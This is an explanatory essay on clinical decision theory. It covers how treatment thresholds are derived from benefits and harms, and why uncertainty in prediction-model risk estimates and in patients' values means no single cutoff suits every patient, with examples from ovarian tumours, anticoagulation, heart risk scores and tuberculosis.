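# Why no single treatment cutoff is robust when both the risk estimate and the patient's threshold are uncertain

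## What a treatment threshold is and how it is calculated

A treatment threshold is the probability of disease at which a person does equally well, on average, with or without a treatment. Treating is the better choice only when the disease is more likely than that. The idea comes from clinical decision theory, the study of how to make medical decisions when the diagnosis is uncertain. Doctors often face such decisions. A surgeon may have to plan an operation on an ovarian tumour seen on ultrasound before a pathologist has examined the tissue. A doctor may suspect a blood clot in the lung of a patient who is allergic to the dye needed for the definitive scan. Waiting for certainty is also a decision, and it can seriously harm a patient who has the disease.

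Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, expressed the idea mathematically in a 1975 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, *Therapeutic Decision Making*. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, know of no earlier derivation. Pauker and Kassirer analysed a simple case, whose assumptions Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*: the patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor must decide whether to give it while the diagnosis is uncertain. Treatment leaves a patient who has the illness better off and a patient who does not have it worse off.

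### The four outcomes and the formula

Two possible choices and two possible states of the patient make four outcomes. Each has a utility, a number for how good that outcome is for the patient. The unit can be the chance of survival, years of life adjusted for their quality, or the patient's own rating, provided all four numbers share it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, label the four like this:

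| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Do not treat | U3 | U4 |

The benefit of treatment, B, is U1 − U3, which is what a person with the disease gains from treatment. The harm, H, is U4 − U2, which is what a person without the disease loses from it. B is net of side effects, because U1 already includes the side effects that a person with the disease suffers.

Now let p be the probability that this patient has the disease. The expected utility of a choice is the value of each outcome it might lead to, weighted by the probability of that outcome and summed. For treating, that is p·U1 + (1 − p)·U2. For not treating, it is p·U3 + (1 − p)·U4. Subtract the second from the first and the gain from treating is

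p·B − (1 − p)·H

With probability p the treatment brings B, and with probability 1 − p it costs H. Treating is better when the first term is the larger. The two are equal when p/(1 − p) = H/B, and solving that for p gives the threshold t:

t = H / (H + B)

The threshold t depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If the treatment would do a healthy person as much harm as it would do a sick person good, t is 50%. If the benefit is nine times the harm, t is 10%. The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how someone weighs harm against benefit. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter in a National Academies Press volume on diagnostic technology, many physicians faced with the allergic patient above would start anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clotting) at a 5 to 10% chance of a clot in the lung. A physician who treats at 5% accepts 19 needless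 treatments for every needed one, and a physician who treats at 10% accepts nine. People who could not put a utility on a haemorrhage can often say how many needless treatments they would accept for each needed one.

Since H equals t·(B + H), the gain from treating can also take a shorter form:

gain = (B + H)(p − t)

The expected net benefit of treatment is a straight line in p that crosses zero at the threshold t and has slope B + H. The loss from making the wrong choice is therefore the distance between p and t, multiplied by B + H, so it is small for a patient whose probability is close to the threshold. The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B, but the loss also depends on their sum, so two treatments can have the same threshold and differ greatly in the loss from a wrong choice. Dominitz and Manski choose a scale on which B and H add up to 1, which makes the loss equal to the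 distance between p and t.

Prevention needs some care, because there the "disease" is an event that has not happened yet. Djulbegovic and colleagues take patients who had already had a clot and finished 6 to 12 months of treatment, and ask who should go on with an anticoagulant, rivaroxaban. In the trial they draw on, clots came back in 7.1% of patients on placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, so rivaroxaban prevented about 81% of recurrences. It also raised the rate of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when 81% of a patient's risk of recurrence exceeds 4.8%, which puts the threshold at a risk of 5.9%. The same data yield an absurd threshold of 83% for anyone who works the 7.1% into the size of the benefit and then asks how probable a clot must be, since the rarity of the event then counts twice. (Djulbegovic and colleagues also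 give a version with a weight for how much the patient minds a bleed compared with a clot.)

### A worked case: ovarian tumours

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) calculates a threshold for ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The model uses the woman's age, a blood marker, several features of the tumour on ultrasound and whether she attends a specialist cancer centre. The paper measures the harm of each outcome as the percentage of women who would die or become severely ill.

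A missed cancer has a loss of 95, because the diagnosis comes late and a general surgeon or gynaecologist operates instead of a cancer unit. A cancer that doctors find and treat has a loss of 15, because some women die anyway and the treatment does damage. Surgery on a benign tumour has a loss of 5, for complications such as a clot in the lung or an obstructed bowel. Leaving a benign tumour alone has a loss of 0, because the woman has only an ultrasound scan. So B is 95 − 15 = 80, H is 5 − 0 = 5, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%.

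For a woman whose risk is 10%, the gain from treatment is 85 × (0.10 − 0.059), or about 3.5. If a hundred women like her were all treated, about 3.5 fewer would die or fall severely ill than if none were. Comparing the expected losses gives the same answer, since the loss is 0.10 × 15 + 0.90 × 5 = 6 with treatment and 0.10 × 95 = 9.5 without it. For a woman whose risk is 3%, treatment raises the expected loss from 2.85 to 5.3, a gain of about −2.5. At a risk of 50%, the gain is 37.5, and withholding treatment would be a serious mistake.

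As Dominitz and Manski stress, an error in the estimated risk leads to a wrong decision only when the estimate and the true risk fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose the model estimates a woman's risk at 30% when it is really 60%. Both figures are far above the 6% threshold, so she is treated either way and the error does her no harm. If the model estimates 5% when the true risk is 7%, she goes without treatment that she should have had, and the loss is about 1 point.

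The 6% threshold depends on the four costs used to calculate it. If surgery on a benign tumour had a cost of 10, the threshold would be 11%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts often recommend 10% for ADNEX when the choice is between advanced and conservative surgery. A 10% threshold implies accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer that gets one, compared with sixteen under the costs of Wynants and colleagues.

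The calculation so far assumes that the doctor must act on what is already known. At a risk of exactly 6%, treating and not treating are equal in expectation, but a woman with cancer who goes untreated still loses 80 points, so a test that could show whether she has cancer may be very useful. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds testing as a third option, which replaces the single threshold with two. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would not make treatment worthwhile, or not by enough to outweigh the harm of the test. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because a negative result would not be reassuring enough to justify withholding treatment. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result. *Derivation of No Treat-Test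 and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) derives both thresholds from the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects), its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) and the harm of the test itself, T. The lower threshold is [(1 − specificity)·H + T] / [sensitivity·B + (1 − specificity)·H], and the upper one is [specificity·H − T] / [(1 − sensitivity)·B + specificity·H]. With the ovarian values of B and H and a harmless test that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, testing is the best option at risks from 0.7% to 36%. If the test itself does half a point of harm, the range narrows to 1.4% to 32%.

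### Cutoffs taken from the data alone

Analysts often ignore the harms of misclassification and use a dataset to choose a cutoff, which is a single probability that a guideline or tool applies to everyone, whatever each person's own threshold. In Wynants and colleagues' study of ADNEX, 41% of the women had cancer, and a cutoff of 31% misclassified the fewest women. Setting the cutoff equal to the prevalence, another popular choice, gives 41%. Both are several times higher than the 6% that follows from the harms. The table applies the sensitivity and specificity they found at each cutoff to 1,000 women, 410 of them with cancer. Its last column uses their figures for the harms to calculate how many more women would die or fall severely ill than under perfect classification.

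| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | Benign tumours treated | Total errors | Extra deaths and severe illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (from the costs) | 98% | 61% | 8 | 230 | 238 | 18 |
| 31% (fewest errors) | 88% | 85% | 49 | 89 | 138 | 44 |
| 41% (prevalence) | 83% | 88% | 70 | 71 | 141 | 59 |

The 6% cutoff makes by far the most errors but does the least damage, because under the harm values above, missing a cancer is sixteen times as bad as operating on a benign tumour. People who choose the cutoff with the fewest errors are treating the two mistakes as equally bad, usually without noticing.

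If the two errors weigh the same, B equals H and the formula puts the threshold at 50%, so the total number of errors should have been lowest there. It was lowest at 31% because of the model's calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies in groups of patients. With good calibration, about 30 of every 100 women with a predicted risk of 30% turn out to have cancer. The published sensitivities and specificities imply that roughly 62% of the women to whom ADNEX gave a risk between 31% and 50% had cancer. The model's predictions in that range were too low, so lowering the cutoff from 50% to 31% caught more additional cancers than it added false alarms. A cutoff chosen from a dataset therefore reflects that dataset's prediction errors as well as a value judgement. It also depends on chance. Wynants and colleagues warn that a different sample from the same population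 could produce a different "best" cutoff, especially if the sample is small.

The 41% cutoff implies a stranger judgement about the harms of the two errors. With a well-calibrated model, setting the cutoff at the prevalence maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Although the index adds the two rates without weights, Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that it is equivalent to a decision analysis in which the weight on errors among the sick, as a share of the total, equals the proportion of healthy people in the population. At a prevalence of 41%, a missed cancer is then only about 1.4 times as bad as a needless operation. At 25% it would be three times as bad, and at 75% a third as bad, even though only the mix of people in the clinic has changed. Smits doubts that an oncologist would value a missed lung cancer differently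 in men and in women because the disease is more common in men. He accepts that the index can suit a health system that screens a low-risk population, where a positive result leads only to a visit to the doctor, but he objects to using it by default.

A treatment threshold can depend heavily on the method used to set it. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism* compares decision analysis with four other ways of setting the cutoff at which hospital patients should get drugs to prevent clots. The cutoffs differed more than tenfold, and the share of patients who counted as high risk differed more than thirtyfold.

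### From one person's threshold to everyone's cutoff

Deriving the cutoff from benefits and harms removes the arbitrariness from choosing one, and Pauker and Kassirer meant doctors to work this way. As Edgell, McCabe and LaJoie describe the approach in *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making*, analysts would calculate a threshold for each disease in advance, using utilities from population norms, and the doctor would only have to judge the probability of disease and compare it with the threshold.

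Clinical guidelines now do much the same with a risk model in place of the doctor's judgement. Dominitz and Manski cite an American breast cancer guideline that recommends considering preventive drugs when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive cancer is above 1.66%. The prediction comes from a public online tool, and the choice is based on a point estimate, a single probability without the range around it. The decision maker acts as if this estimate were accurate, which Dominitz and Manski call plug-in prediction.

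A universal cutoff of 1.66% is sound if the risk estimate is accurate and every woman has the ratio of harm to benefit used to derive that cutoff. The formula guarantees neither condition. It compares one patient's risk, p, with that patient's threshold, t, to determine which choice is better for them. Even a well-calibrated model is accurate only for groups, and *The threshold model revisited* acknowledges that an individual patient's risk is ultimately unknowable. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* uses the same ratio of loss to loss plus benefit but lets both the ratio and the probability vary between patients. The question is whether any single cutoff can still sort patients correctly when p is known only to within a range, and when t differs between people or is itself uncertain.

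## How uncertain one patient's probability is

The p in the threshold formula stands for one patient's probability of disease, but the evidence for it comes from other people. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of Angelina Jolie, who had both breasts removed as a precaution and wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026), the doctors presumably placed her in the group of women with the same faulty gene, BRCA1, and looked up how often women in that group get the disease. But she also belonged to many other groups, such as women with the gene who were her age and women with the gene who shared her family history. The rates in these groups may differ, and the data do not settle which rate is hers.

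A patient belongs to many groups with different rates of disease, and philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that a group matching a person on every known fact has too few members for anyone to estimate a rate, so somebody has to choose which facts count. In a prediction model, this means choosing the predictors. The risk the model gives a woman is the frequency of disease among women with the same predictor values, so a different set of predictors puts her in a different group and can change her risk. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. Dawid also starts from individual risks and asks what they imply about groups. This approach leads to essentially one value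 for each person, but only relative to a stated body of information, and usually nobody can calculate it. He thinks people can still use the idea in practice if they keep its pitfalls in mind.

### Chance in the outcome and doubt about the risk

Suppose that exactly 10 of every 100 women with a certain set of findings have ovarian cancer. Whether any one of them has it is still uncertain, even though the 10% is correct. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and the threshold formula already accounts for it. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the 10% itself, since the true figure for such women might be 4% or 20%. The formula does not account for this doubt, and it is the kind that can put a patient on the wrong side of a threshold.

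What counts as chance rather than doubt depends on what people can measure. To most gamblers a spin of the roulette wheel is pure chance, but Höltgen recalls that in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted it better and used it in casinos. A new blood test can likewise make a disease more predictable.

Barreñada and colleagues divide the uncertainty in a risk estimate into three kinds. Estimation uncertainty comes from limited data, model uncertainty from choices in building the model, and applicability uncertainty from using the model in a different population or with different measurements.

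### Limited data and the bootstrap

If two teams each recruited 500 patients from the same population and built a model in the same way, they would get different equations and give the same patient different risk estimates. A research team normally has only one sample, but it can use the bootstrap to assess, from that sample, how much a patient's risk estimate might have changed with another.

The team draws patients at random from its dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new sample as large as the original, in which some patients appear several times and others not at all. It repeats the full model-building procedure on this sample, including any step that selects predictors, and uses the resulting model to calculate the risk of the patient in question. Doing this a thousand or ten thousand times gives that many risk estimates for the same patient, and removing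 the lowest and highest 2.5% leaves a 95% range.

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) compares two models that estimate the chance of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. One was built on 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died, and the other on a random 500 of those patients, of whom 35 died. Both started from the same eight predictors. For one patient, the small model gave a risk of 24%, with a 95% range of about 8% to 58%. Since 7% of all the patients died, the small dataset was compatible with this patient having a risk barely above average or being more likely to die than to survive. The ranges from the large dataset were much narrower.

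The bootstrap imitates only the drawing of a new sample, so its range can mislead if the original patients do not resemble the people the model will be used for. It also repeats one team's method, so it cannot show what another method would have given. It can still matter to a decision, because the average of the bootstrap risks can fall on the other side of a threshold from the model's own estimate. Riley and colleagues show this for a man considering a prostate biopsy.

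Patients and doctors rarely see such ranges. Most published models give only a point estimate, and a hospital would need extra material from the original team, such as all the bootstrap models or the dataset itself, to calculate a range for a new patient. CRASH, a tool for people with traumatic brain injury, does show a range. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a range of 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT, another tool for the same injury, shows only the single number. The range also tends to be wider for patients with unusual characteristics, because the data include few people like them. Riley and colleagues cite a model of cancer patients' need for acute care after chemotherapy in which predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups.

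### 59,400 models for the same hundred women

Larger samples shrink estimation uncertainty but do far less to reduce the uncertainty that comes from choices in building a model. Competent analysts choose different types of model, predictors and ways of handling continuous measurements such as age. Some analysts also make poor choices, such as discarding every patient with a missing value.

Applicability uncertainty remains even if everyone builds models the same way. Laboratories measure blood markers with different kits, two doctors can read the same ultrasound scan differently, and patients differ between hospitals. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for obstructed coronary arteries developed at 18 European and American centres, where 31% of the patients had the condition. In Innsbruck, where 44% had it, the model's predictions were too high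 overall and too extreme, although the higher prevalence might have suggested they would be too low.

Barreñada and colleagues measured all three kinds of uncertainty together for ovarian tumours, the same clinical problem as in the worked case. They used data on 1,122 women who had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, between 1999 and 2015, and set 100 of them aside as test patients. To draw large training samples, they generated synthetic patients who resembled the real ones. Their preferred model was a regression with six predictors: age, tumour size, the tumour's proportion of solid tissue, a blood marker, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether the scan showed small projections with blood flow.

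They then varied this procedure by combining 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining the measurements or filling in missing ones, and 3 choices of training hospital (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). Some of the 33 ways use machine learning methods that combine many decision trees. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples, which gave 59,400 models for each of three training sample sizes. Every model estimated the risk for the same 100 women, and the table gives averages over those women. The last two columns show the percentage of models that put a woman on the opposite side of a 10% cutoff from the majority, which cannot exceed 50%.

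| Training patients | 95% range of a woman's risk, estimation only | 95% range, all sources | Models in the minority, estimation only | Models in the minority, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points | 1% | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, an analyst who looked only at estimation uncertainty would report a range of 4 percentage points, about a tenth of the full range. For one woman the estimates covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 100%. The usual test of performance, discrimination, hardly reflected this variation. Discrimination is the chance that a woman with cancer gets a higher risk estimate than a woman without, and the models' average stayed at 0.92 to 0.93. The 11% is also an average. For some women every model's estimate fell on the same side of the cutoff,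 and for others the estimates split evenly.

Some of the 59,400 models were poor, however. Barreñada and colleagues also calculated each model's relative utility, which measures its value for decisions and is zero or less when the model has no value. The median was 0.18 with the largest samples, but the worst model scored −1.5, and a careful hospital would have rejected it after testing. The 39 points therefore include the errors of poor models as well as disagreement among good ones. Cancer was also common in this group (37%), which makes the ranges wider than they would be for a rare disease. Other features of the study narrow the ranges. All the models used the same six predictors, so the study never changed the most obvious part of the reference class, and models do unusually well on ovarian tumours. Barreñada and colleagues think that on balance they underestimated the uncertainty.

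### Heart risk scores in English general practice

Earlier studies had found similar disagreement in QRISK, a score that general practitioners in England routinely use to estimate a person's chance of developing heart disease or having a stroke in the next ten years. At the time, a risk of 10% or more made someone eligible for a statin. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, rebuilt QRISK2, the version then in use, from the records of 3.9 million patients. They then added the extra variables of its successor QRISK3, further risk factors such as alcohol abuse, the calendar year and the patient's region, and finally improved how they filled in missing measurements.

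Women with a risk of 9 to 10% in the first model had risks of 4.4% to 16.3% in the last one, although the ordinary confidence interval for these women was 9.1% to 9.9%. Discrimination barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87. Much of the spread arose because rates of cardiovascular disease had been falling by about 4% a year and the first model did not account for calendar year. Pate and colleagues estimated that switching to the last model would have moved 3.8 million of the 6.7 million people in England who were above the 10% cutoff to below it. Modelers can correct an omission like that, so this part of the uncertainty can be reduced.

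Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2019), in *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data*, added each patient's general practice to QRISK3 and left the rest of the model unchanged. Among patients with a QRISK3 risk of 10%, the new risks ran from 7.2% to 13.7%. Data simulated without any real differences between practices showed very little of this spread. This is an example of the reference class problem, because 10% may be right for people across the country with a certain profile, and 13.7% may be right for those of them who attend a certain practice. Some of the difference may come from the records rather than the patients, because practices varied greatly in how much they recorded.

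A year later, the largest comparison of methods, *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020), applied 19 prediction techniques to 3.66 million patients and found discrimination of about 0.87 for all of them. Patients with a QRISK3 risk of about 10% had risks of 2.9% to 9.2% in a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 2.4% to 7.2% in a neural network. Of the patients above 7.5% in QRISK3, 57.8% would have fallen below 7.5% with another model. However, many patients move away or die before ten years are up, and several of the machine learning methods counted them as staying free of heart disease, which made the predicted risks too low. The neural network's whole range lies below the QRISK3 figure, which suggests a bias shared across patients more than uncertainty about individuals.

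*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compares five kinds of model, each trained on the same 6,087 people with a suspected clot in a deep vein of the leg, using the same six predictors. The random forest and the support vector machine were poorly calibrated. The other three were better calibrated and all had a discrimination of 0.84, yet they sorted patients differently at the 2% cutoff. Ordinary regression caught 98% of the clots and cleared 31% of the people without one, while the neural network caught 82% and cleared 75%. Ridge regression, which pulls predictions towards the average, gave nobody a risk below 2%, so it caught every clot and cleared no one.

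Even here, some of the disagreement between models is error. About 5% of the people whom the neural network cleared did have a clot, so its lowest risks were too low, even though its calibration looked good over the whole scale. The disagreement affects the decision when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the 2% cutoff. One patient had a risk of 2.8% from ridge regression and about 1% from ordinary regression and the neural network, so the choice of model determined whether this person counted as a suspected case. Another had a risk of 37% from the neural network and 3% from the random forest, a much larger gap, but the decision is the same because both figures are above 2%. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* reports the same pattern for models tuned to different measures of performance. Many differed strongly in their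 individual predictions, but most agreed on how to classify more than 70% of patients.

### Doctors' own estimates

Pate and colleagues advise doctors to supplement a risk score with clinical judgement, but judgement has large errors too. Morgan and colleagues gave 553 medical practitioners four scenarios, on pneumonia, breast cancer, coronary artery disease and bacteria in the urine without symptoms, and asked them how probable the disease was before and after a test. The practitioners widely overestimated the probability at both stages, compared with estimates from research evidence.

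The practitioners may have judged the diseases more accurately than their answers suggest. A doctor asked for a probability may give a number closer to how strongly they would want to act, which also depends on how bad it would be to miss the disease. In one simple model of this habit, the odds a doctor reports are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the harm of missing the disease to the harm of treating needlessly. With a ratio of 16, as in the ovarian example, a true probability of 5% is reported as 46%. Ratios of about 16 to 21 would account for the answers on pneumonia, breast cancer and coronary disease. Nobody has shown that this is what happened. If it did, the reported numbers would be no safer to use, because the threshold already includes the harms and a doctor who compares such a probability with it counts them twice.

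### Good for the population, unsure about the patient

Despite their results, Barreñada and colleagues argue that a prediction model is worth using if decisions based on it lead to better outcomes across a population, even though another model of equal value might give many of the same patients different advice.

Höltgen supplies the mathematics behind this reply. From calibrated predictions, a decision maker can work out how many events will occur, but not which patients will have them. When every patient stands to gain or lose the same amounts, the total outcome depends only on that number, so the policy with the higher expected utility also produces the higher total. With the harms from the ovarian example, operating on 1,000 women with a well-calibrated risk of 10% spares a net 35 women death or severe illness, whichever of them have cancer.

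Suppose that one more measurement would have divided these women into 500 with a risk of 4% and 500 with a risk of 16%. Operating on the first 500 saves 16 women from death or severe illness and inflicts it on 24. Operating on the second 500 saves 64 and harms 21. Operating on all 1,000 is still far better than operating on none, so the population argument holds. But operating only on the second group would raise the net gain from 35 to 43 and spare the first group an operation that is more likely to harm than help them. The model's calibration at 10% would not reveal this.

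Höltgen's proof also requires the predictions to be at least approximately calibrated within each set of patients who have the same utilities, not only across all patients. If the women who most dread surgery are also those whose risk the model overestimates, good calibration over all women does not protect them. Calibration for every combination of predictor values would be enough, but Van Calster and colleagues call that goal utopic. Unstable models can fall short of much weaker standards. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) reports that instability in individual risks ultimately led to miscalibration in new data. A model built on 500 patients may therefore be miscalibrated across the population as well as unreliable for individual patients.

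If a model passes these tests, the reply justifies using it as a policy, but it does not make the advice to a particular patient reliable. That hardly matters for someone whose whole range lies on one side of the cutoff. If the range straddles the cutoff, the advice may depend on which of several equally good models the hospital uses. How much a range matters also depends on the person. Riley and colleagues imagine two men, each with an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5% and a range of 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might reasonably seek no further information, while a healthy man of 40 might want more before deciding.

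## Why patients and doctors do not share one threshold

The formula for a treatment threshold is short, but it needs values for benefit and harm, which vary for several reasons. Trials measure a treatment's effects only to within a range. People differ in how much they mind a given outcome, and would still differ if they all knew the same facts. When researchers interview people about these preferences, the answers are inconsistent. Theorists also disagree about what belongs in the formula, especially whether to count the regret a person expects to feel after a wrong decision.

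### Weighing a bleed against a clot

Djulbegovic and colleagues build the patient's values into the formula. They use a weight, here called w, for how bad the harm of treatment is compared with the event that treatment prevents. If w is 1, a bleed is as bad as a clot, and if w is 0.5, it is half as bad. Suppose that a share M of untreated people with a disease suffer some bad event, that treatment prevents a fraction E of those events, and that it harms a share h of everyone who takes it. Treatment then costs a person without the disease w·h. It gives a person with the disease E·M − w·h, net of side effects. With these values for H and B, the threshold H/(H + B) becomes

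t = w·h / (E·M)

This is the right threshold when the disease and the bad event are separate things, such as a cancer that a pathologist can confirm and the death it may cause. When a patient has already had a clot, nobody doubts the tendency to clot, so the probability of disease is 1. Setting t to 1 and solving for M turns the threshold into a risk of the event itself:

M = w·h / E

For rivaroxaban, with E at 81%, h at 4.8% and w at 1, the threshold is 5.9%, as in the earlier example. One edition of the American College of Chest Physicians guidelines also gave serious bleeding and a new clot equal importance, in effect setting w at 1 for everybody. According to research that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, most patients consider a bleed only about three-quarters as bad as a clot. At that weight the threshold falls to 4.4%.

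Djulbegovic and colleagues extend the range down to 0.3%, for a patient who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot. The 0.3% comes from a misreading of Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001), who interviewed people about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*. Many patients in that study accepted 22 extra bleeds to prevent eight strokes, so they considered a bleed at most 0.36 times as bad as a stroke. If the same weight applied to clots, the threshold would be about 2.1% or lower.

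What counts as a bleed also matters. *Oral Rivaroxaban for Symptomatic Venous Thromboembolism* (Bauersachs, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2010) reports the trial behind the example. Four of the 598 patients on the drug had major bleeding, and none of the 590 on placebo did. Milder bleeds that still needed attention, such as nosebleeds and blood in the urine, occurred in 5.4% of patients on the drug and 1.2% of those on placebo. The 4.8 points include both kinds, although Djulbegovic and colleagues call all of it major bleeding. With w at 1, the calculation therefore gives a troublesome nosebleed the same weight as a clot in the lung.

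Patients care more about avoiding a major bleed than a milder one. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences* describes a choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments and a statistical model infers how much each outcome matters to them. For the 152 Japanese patients, a disabling stroke mattered 2.6 times as much as a major bleed outside the skull and 16 times as much as a milder bleed, so a major bleed mattered about six times as much as a milder one.

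The trial also measured both effects of the drug imprecisely. The 95% confidence interval for the share of clots prevented runs from 61% to 91%. A standard calculation from the bleeding counts gives a range of 2.7 to 6.9 percentage points for the extra bleeding. The table starts from the 5.9% threshold and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Risk of another clot above which the drug is worth taking |
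|---|---|
| Drug prevents 81% of clots, 4.8 points of extra bleeding, a bleed as bad as a clot | 5.9% |
| Drug prevents only 61% of clots, or as many as 91% | 7.9% or 5.3% |
| Extra bleeding of only 2.7 points, or as much as 6.9 | 3.4% or 8.5% |
| A bleed three-quarters as bad as a clot | 4.4% |
| A bleed 0.36 times as bad as a clot | 2.1% |
| A major bleed as bad as a clot, a milder one a sixth as bad | 1.7% |
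| Only major bleeds count | 0.9% |

In the placebo group, 7.1% of patients had another clot. At that risk, the drug is worth taking under most of these assumptions, but not if it prevents only 61% of clots or adds 6.9 points of bleeding. A larger trial would narrow the ranges in the second and third rows but would not change the rows below them, which depend on how much patients mind each kind of bleed.

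### Tuberculosis: thresholds from 0% to 80%

Doctors who suspect tuberculosis often have to decide without proof, because the available tests miss many cases and laboratory cultures take too long. A review by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, found five studies that estimated the threshold for treating on suspicion. Calculated thresholds were mostly around 2 to 3%, because untreated tuberculosis often kills and the drugs rarely do. Physicians' own intuitive thresholds were between 20 and 50%. Two of the studies allow a direct comparison:

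| Method | Rwanda, 28 health professionals | India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, 242 physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' intuitive judgement | 52.5% | 25% |
| Calculation from published risks | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Calculation from participants' own estimates of the risks | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| The same with regret added (in Rwanda, also costs) | 11.9% | 2.0% |

The larger study, *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues, 2014), had mostly young doctors as participants, with a median age of 28. They considered patients who had symptoms of tuberculosis but no visible bacteria in their sputum. In the published data, about 55% of untreated patients die and 19% suffer lasting illness, which the physicians rated a quarter as bad as death. If death counts as 100 points of harm, the expected harm of missing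 a case is about 60 points. Needless treatment kills 0.09% of people and causes serious side effects in 5.8%, which the physicians rated 60% as bad as death, so its expected harm is about 3.6 points. The treatment threshold is therefore 3.6/(3.6 + 60), or roughly 6%.

The physicians also scored the two mistakes directly on a scale from one to ten. They gave a missed case a median score of 9 and a needless treatment a median of 3, which implies a threshold of 25%. Part of the gap between 6% and 25% comes from the scale, because the lowest threshold it allows is 9%, when a missed case scores 10 and a needless treatment scores 1. The threshold implied by the median ratio of the two scores also differed by country, at about 11% in India, 33% in Pakistan and 42% in Bangladesh.

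The Rwandan professionals estimated a threshold probability themselves, so a cramped scale cannot explain their figure. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that the calculations leave out harms such as the strain on poor health services and the risk of missing another disease once tuberculosis treatment has begun. To raise the threshold from 2.7% to 52.5%, these harms would have to make the total harm of needless treatment about 40 times the harm included in the calculation. For the South Asian physicians, about five times would be enough.

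The calculations also assume that a patient who goes without treatment today never gets it. Doctors can wait and start treatment next week if the patient gets worse, so waiting does much less harm and the threshold is higher. This probably explains much of the pattern in a South African study of patients with HIV. Clinicians read short online descriptions of imaginary patients, with a randomly varied probability of tuberculosis, and chose to test, treat or do neither. The researchers worked out the thresholds from these choices (de Rooij and colleagues do not report how many clinicians took part).

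| Patient with HIV | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital, possible tuberculosis outside the brain | 79.6% | 3.4% |
| Outpatient, possible tuberculosis of the lungs | 74.5% | 29.1% |
| Possible tuberculous meningitis | 51.4% | 0% |

Both columns use the same method, so the difference between them reflects the patient's condition. If treatment is equally harmful to both hospital patients, the first row implies that immediate treatment is worth over a hundred times as much to the unstable one. That is believable only if the stable patient can safely wait. Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, describe the 51.4% as the probability below which clinicians would rather watch and wait. They add that a threshold changes as a patient improves or deteriorates. The same person could therefore have a threshold near 50% on Monday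 and near zero on Wednesday.

The gap between calculated and intuitive thresholds, by contrast, appeared within single groups of physicians thinking about the same disease, so most of it comes from the difference in method. Neither method is clearly right, because calculations omit things that matter and vignettes may only reproduce the guidelines that clinicians already follow, whether or not those guidelines are good.

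### Regret and intuition

De Rooij and colleagues offer another explanation for the high intuitive thresholds, which is that doctors mind causing a death more than failing to prevent one. Some decision theorists have built this kind of feeling into the threshold. In their models, regret is the emotion a person expects to feel after a wrong decision. (Economists also use the word for the loss itself, measured in the same units as the outcomes.)

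The regret threshold has the same form as the ordinary one:

t = 1 / (1 + B₁/H₁)

Here B₁ is how much a doctor or patient would regret failing to treat someone who had the disease, and H₁ is how much they would regret treating someone who did not. The threshold based on regret differs from the earlier one only when these regrets are out of proportion to the real losses.

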